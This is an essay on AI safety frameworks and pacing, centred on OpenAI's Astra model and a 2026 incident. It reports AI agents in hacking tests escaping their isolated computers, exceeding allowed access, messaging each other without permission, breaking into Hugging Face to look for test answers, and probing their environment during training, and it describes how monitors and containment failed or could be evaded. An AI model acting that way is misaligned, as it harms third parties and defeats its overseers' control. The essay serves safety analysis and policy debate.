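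How much evidence is enough depends on what the response costs and how much danger it removes. As a made-up example, suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm:

| Response | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company adds filters | 5 | 50% | 1% |
| One company pauses and others continue | 50 | 5% | 100% |
| All leading companies pause | 200 | 80% | 25% |

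With these numbers, weak evidence easily justifies filters, stronger evidence could justify a joint pause, and no evidence could justify pausing alone. Most of the disagreement comes from the middle row. Karnofsky thinks a company that pauses alone removes little risk and may even add some. If its pause persuaded competitors to join, or if its own model were the main danger, pausing would remove a much larger share of the risk, and much weaker evidence would justify it.

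The risk of false alarms is therefore a better argument against a long unilateral pause than against precaution in general. A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads to a minor, reversible step, such as closer monitoring or a few weeks' delay. Regulators of recombinant DNA started with strict precautions and relaxed them when experiments turned out well. The same approach is more burdensome for AI if the tests stay inconclusive, because a company may never get good enough evidence to relax its precautions. But inconclusive tests don't make it safe to carry on without them.

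Anthropic accepts much of this argument in its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, it wants developers to make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It wants an especially high standard of evidence because the models may have helped produce it. Under such a rule, an inconclusive test would count against the developer. Anthropic hasn't committed to following the rule if other developers don't, so it can still decide for itself what to do after an inconclusive test.

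## OpenAI's Astra and a threshold reached before its safeguards were written

In August 2026, OpenAI also got an unclear test result, but under a stricter rule than Anthropic's. Its new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI hadn't yet specified the safeguards for that level, so its 2025 framework required it to halt development until it specified them.

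A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI feared that such a model could let one person cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already pointed out this gap in the framework. It added that OpenAI didn't mention a safety buffer and hardly mentioned forecasting. The lower High threshold could still have served as a warning. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, ten months after publishing the framework. That left about six months to write the Critical safeguards before Astra's test results came in.

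### The Hugging Face incident

By then, a different OpenAI model had already done damage. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It also tested how well its models could hack, reducing their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. During these tests, AI agents (models working on their own over many steps) escaped from the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

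| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared system, without permission |
| May 26 | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of behavior |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI starts a security response after an outage the agents caused |
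| July 8 | OpenAI finishes repairs, and agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Hugging Face's account comes from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert. Axios also reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also got into systems used by a customer of another company,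 Modal Labs, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

This was far short of what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm, but it's a rare case in which both lead time and response time can be measured. The first unauthorized internet access came 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after that first access, so its response was eight days too slow. Counting from the June alert, OpenAI had 14 days to respond and took 22.

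OpenAI was slow to act because the people leading the July 5 response didn't know about the agents' messages to each other, or understand what they meant, even though another team had seen some of this activity in late May. Building new safeguards didn't cause the delay, since staff began stopping the tests the same day they investigated the July 19 alert. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the escaped model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

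### Four weeks from doubt to release

Astra took no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

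Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it planned to revise the framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

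| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical | 0 |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause, the hold and the rewrite | 11 |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run | 21 |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | 25 |
| September 3 | Released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying users to follow within days | 27 |
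| September 20 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | 44 |
| October 1 | Ended that pause | 55 |

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong by September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected web browser.

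The September 20 pause followed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the incident and the company's later rules. OpenAI had put its new security requirements in place by August 28, about three weeks before the pause. A later version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### What the response cost

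OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored, or about a sixth of the combined total. Monitoring uses a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power, because the requirement covers only some of the company's work.

The system is designed to respond much faster than OpenAI did in July, alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff let the test continue after an unclear warning.

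Stronger security also delayed research, and many projects involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' harmless work, including work unrelated to hacking. Computing power was already scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

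### The case that the framework worked

Testing revealed Astra's hacking ability before release, OpenAI slowed down, and safeguards improved. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The improvements were large, at least in OpenAI's own tests. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

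Astra still complied with about one in 12 of the requests, so OpenAI has to rely on its other filters to catch them. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A company also doesn't need to specify its safeguards in advance if it really does stop until it has worked out the right ones. For a technology nobody fully understands, "halt until we know what to do" may be a better rule than a detailed list of safeguards that turn out to be wrong.

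OpenAI's behavior also counts against Karnofsky's worry that a rule requiring a pause pressures a company to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold. OpenAI announced its doubts within a day, before it had confirmed anything. But it delayed its work by only weeks, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if the safeguards were likely to take a year.

### The case that it didn't

OpenAI had 16 months to write its Critical safeguards but finished neither the rules nor the safeguards before it needed them. On September 28, 25 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

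OpenAI didn't announce a complete halt. It let some work on Astra continue in August and restarted the large training run four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. It could argue that its new controls were the missing safeguards, or that the rule didn't apply while the rating was uncertain. Both arguments are reasonable, but under either one OpenAI writes the standard and decides whether it has met it, while it has a valuable product to release.

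OpenAI went from its first public doubt about Astra to safeguards it considered good enough in 25 days, while Anthropic took 20 months to put its ASL-3 safeguards into use. OpenAI had a head start because it had been strengthening its hacking safeguards with each release since February. It may also have set itself an easier standard. Without a written standard from before August, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed to the speed. The second containment failure gives reason to suspect that at least some of the work was unfinished.

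OpenAI learned a great deal from this incident, which it called a "warning shot", but part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. The early signs in May and June were the kind of warning a framework needs, and OpenAI didn't act on them in time.

The response also depended on OpenAI being willing to stop. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and neither company was stopping development altogether. In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui noted that getting them to agree might be difficult. OpenAI didn't think voluntary action was enough, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national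 safety requirements.

The two sides are partly judging different things. The defense is persuasive about Astra's release, which OpenAI could delay for as long as it chose. It is much weaker about the Hugging Face incident, because the danger there didn't depend on a release decision.

### Danger during training and testing

A check before release couldn't have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the break-in, which would mean that the same kind of model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been when customers used it.

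OpenAI was trying to study a hazard under controlled conditions, as scientists had with recombinant DNA, but the test itself created a danger because a model asked to break into computers could also break out of the ones that contain it. If the model is better at hacking than its testers expect, they may discover this only when it gets out. A company therefore has to make the test secure enough for a model with the ability it is testing for, before it knows whether the model has it.

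The model's size gave little warning because it was similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. Sol also took part in the break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, which made them far more capable together than any one would have been alone. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this combined capability.

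OpenAI later found signs of trouble during training as well. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorized messages. Training had sometimes rewarded the probing. OpenAI found these patterns with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the incident, so the version it had in May might have missed them. But it could have looked for them before the model was finished, long before any release decision.

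OpenAI described another case besides the Hugging Face incident in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20. Limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

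In August, OpenAI moved some safeguards earlier. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, whether or not it plans to release the model. For Astra, the monitoring requirement covers any use with tools.

The law may not require as much. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules might not cover the internal model OpenAI blamed for the breach. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law applies to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around human oversight.

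## Ways to keep step-by-step governance workable when growth is fast

OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests eight days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It could have prevented the break-in by recognizing the danger sooner, reacting faster, or developing its models more slowly. It could also have refused to start the tests until someone had shown that the agents couldn't escape. People who want to keep step-by-step governance workable propose much the same changes for the whole industry.

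### Earlier warnings

A larger safety buffer gives an earlier warning, but the buffer a company needs grows steeply with the speed of progress. In the earlier example, the company needed a 14× buffer to guarantee six months to respond, or 48× if the pace doubled. Tests that trigger so far in advance will often give false alarms.

A company can also watch for AI progress speeding up. In a rough research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Forethought considers an AI very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. It sets a warning threshold at twice as fast as in that period.

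The company would measure its software progress every two months. Three years' worth of progress in 18 months would trigger a warning if AI was plausibly the reason. The long period makes a false alarm from a lucky streak less likely. If AI was very likely the reason, a year's worth of progress in six months would also trigger the warning. The company would then pause unless it already had strong protections, including security against state-backed hackers and monitoring that stops a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors.

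Averaging over a long period also delays the warning. Suppose the pace rises steadily, reaching twice the old level after one year and three times after two. Or suppose it triples overnight. Counting the danger as present once the pace has tripled, the warning would come at these times:

| How progress speeds up | Measured over 18 months | Measured over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, tripling in two years | 3 months before the danger | 9 months before |
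| Overnight | 9 months after the danger | 3 months after |

Measuring only every two months can delay each warning by up to two more months.

Forethought adds a second test to catch sudden jumps. A company might give each new model ten AI research tasks, and treat a model that can't do five of them alone as too weak to triple the pace. If a model passes but staff still doubt that it's dangerous, the company could pause, let a few employees use it, and measure how much more they get done. If it then continued, it would reconsider that decision every month for six months. This depends on finding tasks that a dangerous model couldn't fail, and on replacing them as models improve. Anthropic's best tests of this kind were no longer useful by August 2026.

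Anthropic's threshold for automated research also uses a doubling, but crossing it no longer commits the company to pause. Forethought's rule would have been much stricter. Cotra calculated from METR's estimates that Anthropic's software was probably improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That is past Forethought's warning level and close to its danger level, although Cotra's baseline is more recent than Forethought's. Anthropic didn't have security against state-backed hackers, so under Forethought's rule it would have had to pause, probably alone. Karnofsky objects that such a pause removes little risk because competitors carry on, and warning the company earlier doesn't solve that problem.

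### Faster responses

The simplest way to respond faster is to do the slow work before the warning arrives. Anthropic took 20 months to put its ASL-3 safeguards into use, but once a company has working filters, it can usually adapt them to a new model in much less time. A company can do this without its competitors' cooperation, and filters cost far less than a pause, so Karnofsky's objection has little force here. However, a company can only build safeguards in advance if it already knows how to build them.

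AI can do some of the monitoring and security work, which could let safeguards improve along with the models. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI is also investing in using its own models to attack its defenses continuously, and expects models to do most of its security work soon.

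But a monitor can miss things too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. A monitor that relies on that reasoning could overlook a plan that the model doesn't write down.

In November OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, for models its own staff use, and for models it releases. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company now trains its models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

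A 35-second shutdown is very fast, but shutting down the tests didn't cause the long delay in July. A faster off switch would have made no difference after the June alert, because nobody decided to use it. Even under the August rules, raising and checking an alert can take an hour, in which case the shutdown is only about 1% of the response time.

The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because it means nobody has to decide how to respond to one unmistakable sign of trouble. It could have stopped the agent that got onto the internet in May, if the monitor had detected it. Somebody still has to interpret other signs. For example, an agent that leaves a message for other agents might be planning an escape or just doing its job badly.

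After stopping a job, staff also have to work out how to make the next model safe. They have to find out what went wrong, change the training, and check that the change worked, which can take weeks or months. They have that time only if the company is willing to wait. OpenAI has written that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

### Making slow growth a policy

Defenders of step-by-step revision have mostly hoped that capability would grow gradually. Companies or governments could instead cap the growth rate based on how quickly they can respond. For example, a company that uses Anthropic's 2023 buffer and test interval and needs six months to respond could let effective compute grow by at most 2.25× a year, instead of 12×.

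Forethought proposes that each company set its own speed limit. The company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models under its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. It could raise the limit if it improved those procedures. Faster progress requires more frequent tests and quicker outside approval. It also leaves less time to discover risks that nobody was testing for, and for employees to speak up if the company breaks its own rules.

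A company can get around such a limit by writing a new policy with a higher number, as Anthropic has done with other commitments, or by exceeding the limit when keeping to it would mean falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". OpenAI's framework has a similar exception (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, 2025). These exceptions are sensible for a careful company facing a reckless one, but most companies think they are the careful one. If two rivals each believe this, both can use the exception to speed up.

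A commitment to pause is the strictest way to limit the speed of development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three early company policies it compared all set conditions for halting development. A pause works even if the company has badly misjudged its safety buffer. Anthropic dropped its commitment mainly on the grounds that competitors would carry on, but that reason is much weaker if everyone slows down together.

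In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. The first step is the only one a company can take without its competitors. It makes a slowdown easier to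 verify but doesn't itself slow development.

### What to limit

Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to implement it. Several people have tried to answer this.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government start with a temporary pause, which it could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could then resume research under one of two rules.

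The first rule would control how companies divide their computing power. They might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

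The second rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This weakens the feedback loop directly, because a new model can't immediately help build its successor. The rule also gets stricter as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a nine-month-old model is about 6.4× behind the newest one. If the pace doubles, it's about 42× behind. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much might accept this rule, because if they're right, it would do little to hold companies back. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which gets difficult when the same model writes code for everything a company does.

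In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler version, which caps the share of computing power that companies can use to make models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more lasting.

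Lifland and colleagues also calculate that a fixed cap would cause most of its delay while models were still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can help more with safety research. A cap could also leave a compute overhang, and they warn that this spare computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff if a long international slowdown collapsed.

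The think tank IFP would apply limits only when they become necessary. Policymakers would decide which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. IFP wants to avoid penalizing more cautious companies, which is a good principle for any limit. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. That might be a reasonable compromise for the economy, but a company that takes seven months to respond could still be too slow.

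### Slowing down without losing to China

If a rule covers every American company, a company no longer has to worry that its domestic rivals will overtake it. Karnofsky's objection then applies to countries, since the United States might slow down while China carries on.

Lifland and colleagues think the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. They put that lead at four to eight months, but China makes much of its progress by learning from American models and algorithms, so they estimate that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Slowing down while improving security could increase the lead, because China would have less to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage could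 shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't.

A year would help greatly with the slow safeguards described earlier, since it would cover a seven-month project with time to spare, or most of a major rewrite. It may not be enough for the hardest problems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. In the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

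They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A domestic slowdown might be enough if alignment takes a year or two of extra work, but a temporary lead over China won't provide enough time if it takes ten.

### OpenAI's rising limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and raise this limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

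Under this plan, a company doesn't have to guess whether it will finish its safeguards before its models become dangerous, because it has to hold the models back until the safeguards are ready. The limit can also rise quickly if safety research goes well. The plan still depends on whether companies can predict what a training run will produce, since a sudden jump in capability could put a model past the limit before anyone has tested it.

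OpenAI suggests measuring progress with *perplexity*. A model reads some text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that did come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

*perplexity = [1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)]^(1/N)*

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is closely related to cross-entropy loss, which Anthropic suggested in 2023 for measuring effective compute.

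It has some advantages over ordinary tests. Anyone with access to a model can calculate it with little compute, and it can still show small improvements after a model has answered every question on a benchmark correctly. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is a poor measure of danger, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also leaves out the gains from better tools, longer runs and agents working together, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face. A company that wanted to stay under the limit could probably also make its model's score worse without making the model less useful. Perplexity might work as a rough measure of how fast capabilities are growing, but companies would still need to test for specific dangers.

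The bigger problem is how little the proposal specifies. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but according to Constantin it doesn't give a number, name anyone to check compliance, or propose a penalty for breaking the rules. Some of the other proposals are much more specific:

| Proposal | First limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
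| Forethought's speed limit | Whatever rate the company considers safe | The company, with outside approval of major decisions |
| Lifland and colleagues' computing shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Auditors working inside companies |
| Lifland and colleagues' age rule | AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors working inside companies |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | 15% of computing power for improving capabilities | An independent auditor |
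| OpenAI's rising limits | None given | Nobody named |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence until it's safe, has also proposed an international agreement with numerical limits. According to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require companies to declare those above 10²². Such limits are easy to state, but they don't cover gains after training from using more computation per task.

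In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That's a little unfair, because OpenAI presents its proposal as a starting point, and a number chosen too early could be badly wrong. But until someone fills the gaps, a company can support the principle and keep going at full speed. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. Karnofsky raised the same problem, and shared rules solve it only if someone can tell whether a competitor is following them.

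### Proof before training continues

All the methods so far need someone to notice danger or set the right speed. A company could rely less on warnings if it had to show that its work was safe before continuing.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition, which also ties the argument to a given context. The context is important for AI because a good argument for releasing a model to customers may not cover testing it internally with the safeguards off.

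Under most frameworks, a company can continue until a test suggests danger. When a safety case is required, it has to wait if a test is inconclusive. Response time then no longer has to be shorter than lead time, because the company doesn't build the more dangerous model until it has finished responding.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry should require structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behavior. The requirement would apply during training instead of just before release. The Hugging Face agents were already showing signs of trouble during training. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to meet the standards of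 aviation or nuclear power.

A made-up safety case for a hacking test shows one of the difficulties. The company might argue that there's a 10% chance each that the agents escape their isolated computers, that the monitor misses it, and that staff fail to stop them in time. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But an agent that is unexpectedly good at hacking might escape, disable the monitor and keep running elsewhere. If the same ability defeats all three safeguards, the chance that all three fail is 10%, a hundred times higher. To know which figure is closer, the company has to know how capable the agents are, which is what the test is meant to find out.

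UK AISI says that researchers don't yet know how to make robust arguments that the most advanced AI systems are safe. They also haven't settled how to specify the main claim that a safety case should prove. A strict requirement for safety cases today could therefore amount to a pause of unknown length, while a loose one could become paperwork that companies complete without changing what they do.

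The strict version works best as a legal requirement for all companies, because a company that imposed it on itself would face the same competition as one that paused. Lifland and colleagues propose that governments give several outside organizations access to AI companies and have these organizations estimate the risk of each company's work over the coming months. Any company above a maximum level of risk would have to make its work safer or slow down. They consider this the best system in principle, because it rewards a company for making its models safer instead of just delaying them.

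Their example of a maximum risk is about a 1% chance per month that each company causes an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, that adds up to roughly a 40% chance over 17 months. They compare this with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They chose such a high maximum because going at full speed carries a 75% risk in their example, and they don't think the United States could get the risk much below 40% without losing its lead over China. A legal requirement to prove safety can therefore permit a high risk if lawmakers think a lower one isn't achievable.

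Writing the law would also take time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Lawmakers could avoid legislating for every new model by passing a general requirement and letting the assessors adjust the details as AI changes. But this gives the assessors a lot of discretion, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure them. A government could also use its influence over the assessors to punish a company it dislikes. A cap on computing power is harder to abuse in these ways because it sets the same limit for every company, but it slows safe work as much as dangerous work.
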